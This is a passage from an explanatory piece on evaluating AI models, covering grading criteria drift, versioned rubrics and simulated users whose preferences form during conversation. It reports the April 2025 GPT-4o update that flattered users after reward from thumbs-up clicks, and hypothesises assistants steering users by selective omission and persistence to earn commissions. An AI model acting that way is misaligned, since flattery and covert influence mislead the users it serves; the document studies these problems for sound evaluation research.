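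If marks out of five and pairwise votes rank two assistants differently, the cause could be the evaluation mode (seeing one answer or two) or the scale (rating or voting). An evaluator can test both by randomly assigning people to rate one answer alone, rate two answers side by side, or vote between two. The mode matters if seeing a second answer changes the ratings. The scale matters if people who rate a pair favor one answer while people who vote on the same pair favor the other.

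Ordinary use can fall between separate and joint evaluation. Hsee and colleagues treat the two as ends of a continuum, since people who see options one at a time may remember earlier ones. For instance, people who had used GPT-4o for months could compare GPT-5 with it, but new users couldn't.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished. The updated model was sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

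OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations, including those of the model's behaviour, showed no serious problem, but none of those it used to decide on a launch specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives some users a new version and compares the results with those of the old one. The users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI went with the users' reactions and later called that the wrong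 decision.

The A/B test was a poor check on what the model had learned from user feedback, because OpenAI's A/B tests also count thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. If the model had learned to earn approval by agreeing with people, that agreement would have counted as an improvement in the test. Testing with more users would only have made that result look more certain.

Evaluability, or how easily a quality can be judged, may help explain why users didn't object. Someone who shares a business plan can immediately tell whether the reply is encouraging. It is much harder for them to judge whether the plan deserves encouragement, and they can't see that the model has praised other people's plans just as warmly. Showing users a second, franker answer might help, but some would still vote for the praise. An expert who has tried many versions on many requests is more likely to notice the pattern.

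In its first statement, quoted on its forum, OpenAI blamed GPT-4o's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback (*Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025). This is a reason to collect some ratings after people have acted on an answer.

OpenAI included no figures from the A/B test in its account and called its explanation an early assessment. It had changed several things at once, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs signal contributed. The users who liked the model may not have changed their minds, because a person can enjoy each flattering answer and still object to an assistant that flatters everyone. OpenAI later promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B tests look good.

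### Forming criteria by grading

A written criterion such as accuracy keeps a grader from simply rewarding an answer for being pleasant, but the grader first has to know which criteria to write. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *Who Validates the Validators?* using EvalGen, a tool for building automated checks of a language model's outputs in four steps.

1. A language model reads the prompt that the user wants to test and suggests criteria, which the user can edit, delete or add to.
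2. A language model writes several possible checks for each criterion. A check is either a short program or an instruction to another language model that acts as the grader.
3. While the tool prepares these checks, the user marks some outputs good or bad.
4. EvalGen keeps the checks that agree best with the user's marks and reports how closely they agree.

Shankar and colleagues had nine people who used language models in their work try EvalGen. They gave participants a prompt that extracts the names of people, companies and other entities from tweets, along with 100 tweets to run it on. Participants could let EvalGen suggest criteria, write their own, or grade some outputs first.

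In a study by Shankar and colleagues, participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but grading also helped them work out their criteria. The researchers call the resulting change in a grader's standards criteria drift. Five of the nine participants showed it. All five wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and also reinterpreted criteria they already had.

One participant hadn't considered what to do with hashtags until seeing that some outputs contained "#justdoit" and others contained "Nike" without the symbol. The participant then had to decide whether a name taken from a hashtag was acceptable without the #, and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." The participant may have already had a preference without noticing it, or may have had no view until seeing the outputs.

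Two others began by requiring every extracted name to be a proper noun. After seeing how often the outputs broke this rule, they wanted to require only that most of them be proper nouns. They may have realised that an occasional common noun did no harm, or they may have lowered their standard to what the model could manage, which would make the model look better without improving it.

Two participants graded between five and ten outputs before seeing any suggested criteria, and at least one of them still changed their criteria later. When asked whether the final checks matched their grades, participants gave scores from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale, averaging 3.8. The low scores were partly due to EvalGen sometimes misreading a criterion, which no amount of grading could correct.

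Shankar and colleagues' study shows that experienced people can begin grading with a standard that they will soon want to change. They also conclude that nobody can completely determine the criteria before judging outputs, but a short study of nine people working on one task can't establish something so general. A grader who checks whether a sum is correct, for instance, probably needs no examples.

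### Drift, inconsistency and carelessness

A grader can change a mark without changing their standard. People often give slightly different marks to the same thing on different days, and some don't read carefully.

An evaluator can distinguish a drifting standard from random inconsistency by having the grader mark some earlier outputs again, without saying so. If the standard has drifted, the marks should change mostly in one direction and mostly on outputs that the new criterion affects. For example, a grader who now accepts an occasional common noun should raise the marks of outputs that contain one and leave the others alone. Random inconsistency should move marks both up and down, with no connection to any criterion. To detect carelessness, the evaluator can add a few outputs with obvious faults, such as an answer to a different question, which a careless grader will often miss but a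 grader whose standard has drifted will still catch.

A grader's marks can stay consistent even when their standard changes. One participant in the EvalGen study twice marked an output as bad, despite not thinking it was, only to be consistent with earlier grades. The marks therefore didn't show that the participant's standard had changed. Letting graders revise earlier marks reduces the pressure to match them.

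In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) measured how much judgements of the same thing vary. They asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas in their own fields on two occasions, usually a few weeks apart. Each time, a researcher rated six ideas from an AI system and one control idea from a recent paper. The control idea was the same both times, but the researchers didn't know it would return. They scored each idea from 0 to 10 for overall quality and rated it on eight other scales, including originality and clarity.

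The control idea's average score rose by 0.44 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.121, 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 1.01). Individual scores changed far more, with a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. Their reliability was 0.586, where 1 means perfect agreement between the two occasions. Zhang and colleagues calculate that one researcher's score would have to change by about 4.4 points before an evaluator could be confident that the change was more than noise.

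Between the researchers' first and second ratings, the AI system's method of selecting ideas was adjusted to match the first ratings. The newly selected ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the earlier ones, but the score of the unchanged control idea rose by more. Subtracting each researcher's change on the control idea turned the gain into a loss of 0.16 points, with a confidence interval from −0.77 to 0.45.

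Zhang and colleagues' results are too weak to establish their conclusion that the researchers' standards drifted and the apparent gain was temporary. The average rise in the control idea's score may have been noise, and the corrected interval still includes the original gain of 0.29. The study shows more clearly that an evaluator without a control idea could have reported an improvement that the data don't support.

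The study also found no significant change in how much weight the researchers gave each of the eight scales. This is some evidence against criteria drift among experts judging work in their own field. But the scales were the same both times, so a researcher who had started to care about something else could not record it. In the EvalGen study, where participants could add criteria, five wanted to.

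### Criteria written before and after seeing outputs

In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) asked five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had used such services to each write criteria for three requests, such as one for advice on losing weight. Participants first wrote criteria after reading only the request, then revised them or added new ones after reading three answers from different language models. The dietitians wrote the following average numbers of criteria on some of the themes.

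| Theme | Written before seeing answers | Added or revised afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to understand | 0 | 4.2 |
| Visual formatting | 0 | 1.4 |
| Diet safety | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Personalisation | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Follow-up questions | 2.6 | 0.6 |

The last column leaves out earlier criteria that the dietitians kept unchanged, so they may still have cared about follow-up questions. The clearest change is that they wrote about making answers easy to understand only once they had answers to read.

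Some of the new criteria caught real faults. One dietitian, who had already ruled out ketogenic diets and intermittent fasting, also ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling after reading an answer that recommended them. Other criteria just described the answer the dietitian had read. After one answer opened by saying that a food was a poor choice for the user, a dietitian required answers to give such a verdict right away. Szymanski and colleagues therefore ask whether they were observing criteria drift or overfitting, in which criteria become too closely tied to a few examples. An overfitted rubric would favour models that write like the three in the study.

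The study had no group that wrote criteria twice without reading any answers in between, so the dietitians may have moved on to presentation partly because they had already covered nutrition. An evaluator could test this by adding such a group, and could test for overfitting by giving other dietitians three differently written answers. If these dietitians also asked for clarity, that demand would be less likely to come from one model's style.

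Language models also wrote criteria in this study, before and after reading the same answers. Unlike the people, they didn't add criteria for things the answers had missed or got wrong. A rubric written by a language model may therefore fail to penalize the faults in the answers the model was shown.

*Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) presents Attune, a tool meant to reduce the work of finding criteria. Attune has a language model compare pairs of records, such as student essays or descriptions of patients. It uses these comparisons to produce scores, criteria and scoring rules, all of which the user can change.

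Eight experts in healthcare, law, education and AI evaluation used Attune for 35 to 40 minutes each. Five added one or two criteria, and five deleted one to three. A surgeon added age after noticing that blood loss is more dangerous for children. After this first check, participants rarely changed the list. They spent most of the remaining time adjusting individual scores and how the criteria combined. One asked Attune to count examples less and persuasive reasoning more.

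A grader's list of criteria may settle quickly while the importance the grader gives each one keeps changing. The researchers at Duke showed no such change, but nobody had asked them to adjust anything. Attune's participants also started with a list based on all the records, which could have shown them most of what they would otherwise have discovered one record at a time. Or they may have trusted the list too readily. The sessions were too short to show whether the experts would have kept the same criteria a month later.

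### Fixed and versioned rubrics

Changing a rubric during grading can make it impossible to compare assistants, which is why many evaluators would insist on keeping it fixed. Suppose assistants X and Y each extract names from the same 100 tweets, and a grader first requires every name to be a proper noun but later requires only most of them to be. The table shows how many outputs would pass under each rule.

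| Assistant | Every name must be a proper noun | Most names must be proper nouns |
|---|---|---|
| X | 60 | 70 |
| Y | 40 | 85 |

If the grader marks all of X's outputs before changing the rule and all of Y's afterwards, Y wins 85 to 60. If the grader marks Y's outputs first, X wins 70 to 40, so the order of grading decides the result. A fixed rubric prevents this, and it also stops evaluators from changing the rules when they don't like who is winning.

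But a fixed rubric can be consistently wrong. The dietitian's original criteria would have applied equally to every model, yet they would not have penalised any of them for recommending carb cycling, which the dietitian considered harmful.

A versioned rubric is a compromise in which the evaluator lets the criteria change but keeps every version and never compares marks from different versions.

1. Write the first version before seeing any outputs, and save it.
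2. Grade a trial batch that mixes outputs from all the assistants in random order, without their names. Record each change to the criteria and the output that prompted it.
3. Settle on a second version and use it to grade everything again, including the trial batch.
4. Repeat some outputs without telling the graders, to measure how much their marks vary by chance.
5. Report the results under both versions.

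In the example, X wins by 60 to 40 under the first version, and Y wins by 85 to 70 under the second. The evaluator now knows that the winner depends on whether an occasional common noun matters, and can ask the people who will use the names. If the same assistant had won under both versions, the evaluator could have chosen it without settling that question.

Regrading everything takes time, so evaluators often give the job to language models, which don't always apply a rubric faithfully. Chopra and colleagues gave Attune the official guidelines for three sets of records that experts had already scored. Its scores exactly matched the experts' on 86% of patient records, 58% of essays and 62% of product searches. An ordinary scoring prompt with the same guidelines matched on 78%, 41% and 56%. Exact agreement is a strict test, especially for essays on a six-point scale, but people should still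 check a sample of the new marks.

Re-grading also can't remove a bias in the criteria that came from the trial batch. If every assistant in the batch uses bulleted lists, graders may come to expect them and mark down a later assistant that writes good paragraphs. Shankar and colleagues suggest that graders may need to reconsider their criteria whenever the outputs change. When adding a new assistant to the comparison, the evaluator can include some of its outputs in the trial batch. If the criteria change again, the evaluator can re-grade the older assistants using the new criteria.

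## Simulated users whose preferences form during the conversation

People change their standards as they grade, and regrading everything takes time. A simulated user avoids both problems because it costs little to run and applies the same standard in every conversation. Its designers have to decide what it knows at the start, and most give it a complete set of preferences and let it answer any question about them. Two projects from 2026, CoShop and DiscoverLLM, instead use simulated users that need the assistant's help to form some of their preferences.

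### Users who can answer every question

*PREFDISCO* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) turns ten existing sets of test questions into conversations with simulated users. The questions range from competition mathematics to social situations and have correct answers, but users differ in how they want the answer explained. For each question, each user has a hidden profile that lists features of an explanation, such as the amount of jargon. The profile gives the user's preferred value for each feature and a weight w for how much that feature matters. The weights add up to 1. A language model marks the explanation out of five on each feature, and the alignment score is the weighted average of these marks g, Σ w·g.

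One simulated user is Le Thi Lan, a 70-year-old floral designer in Hanoi who needs help with a percentages problem about a school party. Her profile for this problem has 23 preferences, including that she wants clear steps and pictures and would like comparisons with how plants grow. Claude 3.5 Haiku was instructed to find out her preferences. It asked two questions, one about whether she wanted the solution step by step and one to check a detail of the problem. Its explanation scored 2.56, compared with 2.82 when it explained the problem without asking anything.

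A real florist might never have thought of explaining percentages with plants, and might not know whether it would help. The simulated florist would have answered if Claude had asked, because Li and colleagues made their users passive, meaning they answer each question truthfully and volunteer nothing else. The hidden preferences are therefore all unspoken or, at most, unnoticed.

The simulated traveller in *UserBench* works in much the same way. It reveals a preference when the agent asks about the relevant part of the trip, or at random after several turns without progress. It answers only in hints, but it never has to say that it doesn't know.

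With users like these, an assistant has a strong reason to ask as many questions as it can. If a user cares about 3 of 24 possible features and the assistant doesn't know which, eight questions will uncover one of the three on average, and 24 will uncover them all. These users can answer any question at any point, so only the turn limit gives the assistant a reason to stop. In PrefDisco, asking more questions generally went with better alignment (a correlation of 0.445), and Li and colleagues criticise the models for asking only about 1.5 questions on average when they had five turns.

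In PrefDisco, asking extra questions sometimes worsened the models' own performance. In 61 of 210 combinations of model and task, explanations fitted the user's preferences worse when the model had asked about them than when it hadn't. When models had to ask two, four or eight questions, their explanations fitted preferences less well on mathematics and science tasks but better on social ones. Accuracy also fell, from 65.2% when models just answered to 60.1% when they had to ask about preferences first. Most of that drop occurred even when models received the whole profile and asked nothing (61.8%), so they apparently had difficulty solving a problem and tailoring the explanation at the same time.

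*UserBench* also lets an agent score well without learning most of the traveller's preferences. In one version, the agent recommends a single option for each part of the trip, such as the flight or the hotel, while in another it can recommend several and only the best one counts. GPT-4o scored 0.33 out of 1 when limited to one option and 0.71 when allowed several, even though it brought out just 15% of the traveller's preferences in the latter version. Counting only the best option makes sense if the traveller would recognise it in the list, but a traveller who has yet to form most of the relevant preferences might not.

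These incentives matter more when developers use a simulator for training as well as testing. *UserRL* (2025) reuses the *UserBench* traveller as a training environment. *Cold-Start Personalization via Training-Free Priors from Structured World Models* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning on PrefDisco's profiles to train a model to choose questions. On competition mathematics, the model learned to ask every user the same questions, regardless of their answers. Across four subjects, when two users answered a question differently, it changed its next question at most 28% of the time. Another method, which used the correlations between preferences to pick the most informative question, changed its next question 39 to 62% of the time. It reached 80.8% alignment, compared with 68.5% for the trained model.

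Better questions help only users who can answer them. Bose and colleagues describe a pregnant woman who asks what to take for a headache and doesn't know that ibuprofen could harm the fetus. If an assistant asks whether she minds ibuprofen, she will say no. The assistant would have to ask whether she is pregnant, or tell her about the risk so that she can form a preference.

### Three kinds of feature

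Saracay and colleagues built CoPref, a model of users who don't yet know all their preferences. In PrefDisco and UserBench, a user's preference state S_t equals F, the set of all features that could matter, at every turn t. A CoPref user starts with a small part of F. Each feature belongs to one of three types, which determines what adds it to the state. The types come from work on consumer information by the economists Phillip Nelson, Michael Darby and Edi Karni in the early 1970s.

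| Type | Example | Can a question add it? | Can example items add it? | Can an explanation add it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Size | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Experience | How loosely a sweater fits | No | Yes | No |
| Credence | Viscose or lyocell fabric | No | No | Yes |

After each of the assistant's messages, the state becomes

S_{t+1} = S_t ∪ {features that the message brings up in a way that suits their type}.

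A hidden target item x* determines what the user prefers on each feature. In the flight example, suppose the target is C and departure time is an experience feature. If the assistant asks when the user would like to leave, the user is unsure, but if it shows B and C with their departure times, the user realises they want to leave at 8:30. If it shows both flights without the times, the user remains unsure.

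Economists use "experience" more narrowly, for qualities that buyers learn about by using a product. A CoPref user only has to read a description to form a preference. This simulates someone who dislikes an overnight stop as soon as they see it listed, but not the earlier user who thought a 6:00 flight would be fine and realized at three in the morning that it wasn't. A CoPref user who hasn't formed a preference also always says so, whereas a real user may confidently give the wrong answer.

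The evidence for the three types comes from the earlier study of 25 people shopping for a sweater. Saracay and colleagues classed a feature as "experience" if a participant asked for examples and as "credence" if the participant asked for an explanation.

Participants always got the kind of help they chose, and it usually led to an answer. CoPref's rules assume that the other kind would have failed, but the study didn't test this. Some people who asked to see necklines might have done just as well with a paragraph about necklines or a few more seconds to think. An evaluator could find out by randomly assigning everyone who says they are unsure to get examples, an explanation or a reworded question.

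### Shopping with CoShop

CoShop tests assistants on CoPref users. It has 100 simulated shoppers each for clothes, films and books, all played by the language model gpt-oss-120b. CoShop gives the model only the shopper's current preference state, to stop it from using preferences the shopper hasn't formed yet. Each test has four stages.

1. **Conversation.** The assistant talks to the shopper for up to five turns. It can ask up to 20 questions, show up to 10 items, and look up 50 items in the catalogue.
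2. **Research.** The assistant searches alone and can look up another 250 items.
3. **Report.** It recommends five items.
4. **Selection.** The shopper picks one, using only the report and the preferences they have formed.

The researchers measure three things. State completeness is the share of the shopper's possible preferences that have formed by the end of the conversation. Agent recall is how often the target is among the five recommendations. Team accuracy is how often the shopper picks the target, so it can't be higher than agent recall. With GPT-5.2 as the clothes assistant, shoppers formed 46% of their possible preferences, the recommendations included the target 65% of the time, and shoppers picked it 56% of the time. In 9% of conversations, then, the assistant recommended the target but the shopper chose another item.

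The table shows team accuracy. The averages come from the rounded scores.

| Assistant | Clothes | Films | Books | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 42% | 46% | 20% | 36% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 21% | 6% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 35% | 11% | 28% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26% | 23% | 8% | 19% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 15% | 1% | 16% |

No assistant scored above 56% in any domain. Searching was not the main obstacle for the stronger assistants. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 94.3% accuracy when it received all of the shopper's preferences at the start, but only 27.6% when it had to talk to the shopper.

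That comparison exaggerates the effect of users not knowing what they want. The complete list for a film has about 88 preferences, which no assistant could collect in five turns even from a shopper who knew them all. A fairer comparison keeps the conversation and changes only the shopper. With GPT-5.2 as the assistant, team accuracy was 57.0% when shoppers could answer any question and 27.7% with CoPref shoppers.

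GPT-4.1 mini was the best on average, though it is smaller and older than GPT-5.2. It usually used all five turns, while GPT-5.2 ended 37% of its conversations after two and did more of its work in the research stage. GPT-5.2 also used a fifth of its questions to confirm things the shopper had already said. When one shopper asked for an ensemble film with a strong female lead, GPT-5.2 asked how strict each requirement was instead of showing any films. Newer models than these five may behave differently.

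None of the assistants volunteered technical explanations, so shoppers never formed preferences about credence features, which make up about a quarter of the features for clothes. The assistants showed plenty of items, but in 35% of GPT-4.1 mini's conversations, a shopper asked for more detail about an item and learned nothing new. Claude Haiku 4.5 invented items that weren't in the catalogue in 47% of its conversations.

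With the complete item descriptions that improved GPT-4.1 mini's results, its clothes shoppers formed 73% of their preferences, close to the maximum possible without explanations. Giving it the shopper's past purchases lowered its average accuracy to 24%, and shoppers formed fewer preferences than before. Past purchases may help an assistant guess a shopper's taste, but the shopper still has to be able to recognise the right item.

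The low scores also depend on how the researchers assigned features to types. They used purchase records instead of asking people. If a shopper bought items with the target's value much more often than expected from the catalogue, the feature counted as search. If the shopper bought them about as often as expected, the feature counted as experience. If the value was rare in the catalogue or the shopper tended to avoid it, the feature counted as credence.

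This rule classifies some attributes oddly. Price, which Saracay and colleagues give as a typical search feature, counted as experience for 60 of the 100 clothes shoppers and as credence for 26, so those shoppers can't name a budget when the assistant asks. The author's name counted as credence for all 100 readers, probably because any one author wrote only a few of the 39,050 books. A real reader who wants another novel by a favourite author would say so in the first message, but a simulated one can't until the assistant explains something about the author. CoShop therefore probably underestimates how much assistants can learn by asking, while PrefDisco overestimates it.

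### Near misses in DiscoverLLM

Kim and colleagues study a different problem, where users know roughly what they want but not the details. In their example, someone asks for a personal essay with a "unique tone" but can't say what that means. They find a very emotional draft too much and a more restrained one too distant. After several more drafts, they realise they want an essay that reveals a lot about the writer but holds back the emotion.

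To simulate this, the researchers arrange preferences, which they call intents, in trees that run from general to specific, such as "an animal", then "a pet", then "a cat". They make the trees from finished stories, articles and drawings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lists what is distinctive about a piece, makes the list vaguer in steps, and links each vague item to the more specific ones below it. A piece has about 27 preferences on average, in five or six trees.

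Each preference is undiscovered, emerging or discovered, and this state determines what the simulated user can say about it. For example, the assistant might write a poem about a dog when the user's hidden preference is for a cat.

| State of the preference for a cat | What the user can say |
|---|---|
| Undiscovered | The subject doesn't feel right |
| Emerging | Maybe a smaller, more domestic animal |
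| Discovered | It should be about a cat |

The simulated user can discover a preference only after discovering the more general one above it. For example, a user who has discovered a preference for a pet will discover the preference for a cat as soon as the assistant writes about a cat or asks whether the user would like one. Asking "what type of pet?" has no effect, because the user doesn't know yet.

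Options that are related to a preference but wrong can also move it up one state. Each preference has a threshold, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and each such option in a reply adds 0.25 to that reply's total. If the total is above the threshold, the preference moves up one state and the threshold returns to its starting value. Otherwise, the simulator subtracts the total from the threshold.

Say the threshold for "a cat" is 0.6. A poem about a dog contributes 0.25, which isn't enough, so the threshold drops to 0.35. The assistant then suggests a hamster or a parrot, which together contribute 0.5. That is enough, so the preference becomes emerging and the threshold goes back to 0.6. If the next reply suggests a rabbit, a goldfish and a horse, they together contribute 0.75, and the user can now ask for a cat, although the assistant never mentioned one.

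This is like rejecting flight A and realizing that you dislike overnight stops, except that it hardly matters what the options are. Any three wrong animals bring the simulated user equally close to wanting a cat. A real person might learn more from the hamster than from the horse, or see the dog and decide they want a dog.

### Training on discovery

The simulator also provides a reward for training assistants. Each reply earns one point for every preference it brings out, minus a penalty of up to one point for length:

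R = (newly discovered preferences) − min(λ × max(0, length − τ), 1).

Length is measured in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. In most of the training, λ was 0.001 and τ was 250, so a reply of 650 tokens that brought out two preferences earned 2 − 0.4 = 1.6 points. Because the penalty can't exceed one point, a long reply never scores lower than a short one if it brings out at least one more preference.

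Kim and colleagues trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, on high-reward conversations. They compared the trained models with the original models, both with and without a prompt telling the model to help users discover what they want. The scores below are for Qwen3-8B after five turns. Each score is the share of preferences discovered, excluding those that every model or no model brought out.

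| Version of Qwen3-8B | Creative writing | Technical writing | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 35.2% | 40.7% | 47.0% |
| Original with prompt | 39.0% | 41.3% | 47.0% |
| Full DiscoverLLM training | 45.2% | 48.2% | 48.7% |

The trained model also wrote less than the prompted one. For Llama, training improved scores in creative writing and drawing but not in technical writing, where the original scored 49.1% and the best trained version 49.0%.

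Asking more questions didn't work here. Llama with the prompt mostly asked questions that the simulated users couldn't answer, and did worse than Llama without it. CollabLLM, an earlier model trained to ask for clarification, also did worse than Llama without the prompt. In PrefDisco, asking more questions would have been an advantage. An evaluator who used only one kind of simulated user could therefore pick the wrong assistant for people of the other kind. The trained Llama may suit both kinds, because it also beat CollabLLM on CollabLLM's own simulated users, who know what they want from the start.

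To check that the models hadn't just learned the simulator's quirks, the researchers also replaced the language model that ran it, let users think about all the trees at once, and tripled the effect of near misses. The trained Llama still outscored the best competitor by 6 to 9% each time. In all these versions, users still moved towards a preference fixed in advance.

One simulated conversation shows how the original Qwen3-8B and the trained version behave differently. The user asks for a story about a corporate fugitive who turns out to be the company's chief executive. Both models write a draft, and the user is vaguely unsure about the setting and the technology but can't be more specific, having not yet discovered the relevant preferences.

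The original model keeps the story and changes minor details. None of the changes relates to a hidden preference, so the user can only repeat that something is off. The trained model offers three different directions for the story, one of which helps the user discover preferences for a cyberpunk setting and stolen technology. The user can then ask for both, and the trained model includes them in its next draft.

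### Seventy-five people writing with an assistant

To find out whether real people benefited, Kim and colleagues recruited 75 online participants to write a story, poem or personal essay. Each worked with the original Qwen3-8B, the prompted version or a trained version for at least eight turns, then rated the conversation and the finished piece from 1 to 10.

People who used the trained model gave higher ratings on average, finished sooner and reached high satisfaction earlier, by the third turn. But the differences were small. The share who rated the conversation 8 or higher was 84% with the trained model, 80% with the original and 72% with the prompted version. If each group had 25 people, those shares are 21, 20 and 18 people, so the trained model and the original differ by one person on this measure.

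In their comments, some people said the trained model had anticipated what they were thinking. This could mean that it brought out preferences they already leaned towards, or that it wrote attractive suggestions they were happy to adopt. Others found its options "overwhelming", and one complained that it deleted an idea they had asked it to adjust.

The study also tested whether people keep the preferences they form. A language model flagged conversations in which someone seemed to reverse a preference, and the researchers checked each one. They confirmed reversals in 4 of the 75 conversations (5.3%). One person asked for fantasy and then for a story "grounded in reality", and another asked for free verse and then rhyme.

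The sample is small, so the true rate for tasks like these could be anywhere from 2 to 13%. It could be higher still if the language model missed reversals in the conversations it didn't flag, which nobody checked. People also had little reason to change their minds in a writing task of about 15 minutes. Someone planning a holiday over several weeks might do so more often, especially after seeing what their preferences cost.

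### What both simulators take for granted

CoShop and DiscoverLLM both start from a finished work, such as a film or a story, and treat its features as the simulated user's preferences. A simulated user who gave a film four stars is assumed to have a preference about nearly all of the 92 features in the catalogue, including whether the film has a mentor in it and whether it came out on disc. Some of those features probably had nothing to do with why the person liked the film, and the author of a story may have included a tabby cat without caring what kind of cat it was. If many of the hidden preferences come from incidental features like these, an assistant can lose points for failing to uncover preferences that nobody had.

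Because the target is fixed, learning also always helps, as it does in *ACCORD*'s travel tasks. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real users may begin with no direction at all. The assistant would then have more influence over what they end up wanting, and neither simulator can capture that influence.

In both simulators, users also keep every preference they form. Saracay et al. and Kim et al. argue that this makes the task easier, so real users would only lower the scores. Scores probably would be lower, but a different assistant might also come out best. Suppose one assistant treats everything the user has said as final, and another checks again when the price changes. Checking again wastes a turn with simulated users who never reconsider, but it finds the better flight for a user who would accept the 6:00 flight after all to save $150.

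A language model decides whether the assistant has done enough for a preference to form. In CoShop, gpt-oss-120b reads each message and identifies which features it mentions. It did this correctly for 74% of questions and 94% of items. When it misreads a question, the simulated shopper may not form a preference about a feature the assistant asked about, or may form one about a feature the assistant never brought up.

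These mistakes bias the comparison if gpt-oss-120b interprets some assistants' wording more accurately than others'. The researchers tried to remove this step by making assistants name the exact catalogue feature each time, but that made things worse because the assistants invented names, such as "color" for a column with a much longer title.

DiscoverLLM relies on Gemini 3 Flash for the same judgement, but the researchers had 38 people check parts of the trees. These people judged that about 86% of the linked pairs of preferences concerned the same aspect of the piece, and that in about 85% of those the lower preference was more specific. This supports the structure of the trees, but it doesn't show that a reply that brings out a preference in the simulator would also bring it out in a person.

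### Simulated and real users on the same tasks

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) directly compares simulated users with real ones on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which an assistant changes flights or handles shop orders. Across 165 tasks, 451 people and 31 language models played the user, always with the same assistant.

Their index of similarity runs from 0 to 100 and averages six scores. Four of these compare how users communicate, give information, ask for clarification and react to errors. For each behaviour, the score is

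100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H),

where M is how often the model does something and H is how often people do. If people express uncertainty in 30% of messages and the model does in 10%, it scores 50. The other two scores compare how often the assistant succeeds with each kind of user and how they rate it afterwards.

The best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The model reacted to errors much as people do (87.6, against 93.5 between groups of people), but its style was very different from theirs (45.1, against 87.4). More capable models weren't consistently more realistic. Models specially trained to imitate people did no better, and one scored only 46.9.

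Zhou and colleagues describe simulated users as an "easy mode" that makes assistants look more successful than they are with people. The simulated users cooperated too readily, gave all their information early, rarely seemed unsure, and changed course instead of objecting when the assistant made a mistake. They also rated the assistant too generously. GPT-5.1's ratings of how human the assistant seemed were higher than people's by 55% of the rating scale. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) likewise reports that simulated users are politer than real ones and ask more questions.

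A simulator could go wrong in the same ways even if its rules for how users discover preferences were right. CoShop's simulated shoppers always ask for more detail when an item fits what they know, and they take in every feature the assistant describes. Real shoppers might stop reading or choose the first acceptable sweater. An assistant that sends long descriptions or many options would then do worse with people than with the simulator, as the complaint about overwhelming options suggests.

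But the participants in the τ-bench study were acting from written instructions that stated the customer's goal. They didn't have to discover what they wanted, so the study can't show whether simulated users form preferences as people do. The people in the other two studies had their own preferences, but the sweater shoppers filled in a form instead of talking to an assistant, and the writers had no known set of preferences to compare with a tree.

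A direct test would give real and simulated shoppers the same messages from an assistant, then ask both which features they now care about. Asking after every message would itself draw people's attention to features, so the evaluator would need to stop different groups at different points and question each group only once.

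## Telling discovery from influence

An evaluator who accepts preferences that form during a conversation lets the assistant influence the standard it is judged by. Suppose an airline pays an assistant a commission on flight C. The assistant can earn it by talking users out of flight B, which leaves early. If users come to sincerely dislike early starts, they will choose C, rate it highly and say it was just what they wanted. Users who realised on their own that they hate getting up at three will do the same.

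This can happen even if nobody pays a commission. Users with few demands are easier to satisfy, so an assistant trained to earn high ratings may learn to talk users out of their demands.

### Information and influence

An assistant informs a user when it changes their choice by giving them a more accurate picture of the options. Changing their choice in any other way counts here as influence. A rough check is whether the user would still make the new choice if they had all the relevant information the assistant had, including why it responded as it did.

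Naming a true drawback passes this check. If the assistant says that flight A has an overnight stop and the user refuses A, the user has learned something about the flight. They may never have thought about overnight stops before, but more facts would probably not change their mind.

Selective framing is harder to classify. Suppose flight C is often late. An assistant that earns a commission on C tells the user that flight B means getting up at three, and doesn't mention C's delays. The statement about B is true and useful, but the user now compares a flight with a known drawback to one that seems to have none. If they pick C but would have picked B had they known about the delays, the omission influenced them. The same message can therefore both inform and influence. An evaluator can find out how much the omission mattered by telling the user about the delays and checking whether their choice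 changes.

In the third case, the user turns down C twice and accepts it when the assistant recommends it again. If the assistant added no new information, the user may have taken its persistence as a sign that it knew something they didn't, which is a mistake if it was only trying to meet a sales target. Or they may have just wanted to end the conversation, in which case their preference never changed, even though the booking suggests it did.

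The check won't settle every case, because even when the list of facts is complete, whichever fact comes first may sway a user who has no firm view of early starts.

### Which preferences should count

When an assistant changes what a user wants, the evaluator has to decide whether to judge the assistant by the user's old preferences or the new ones. Carroll, Foote and colleagues study this choice mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024).

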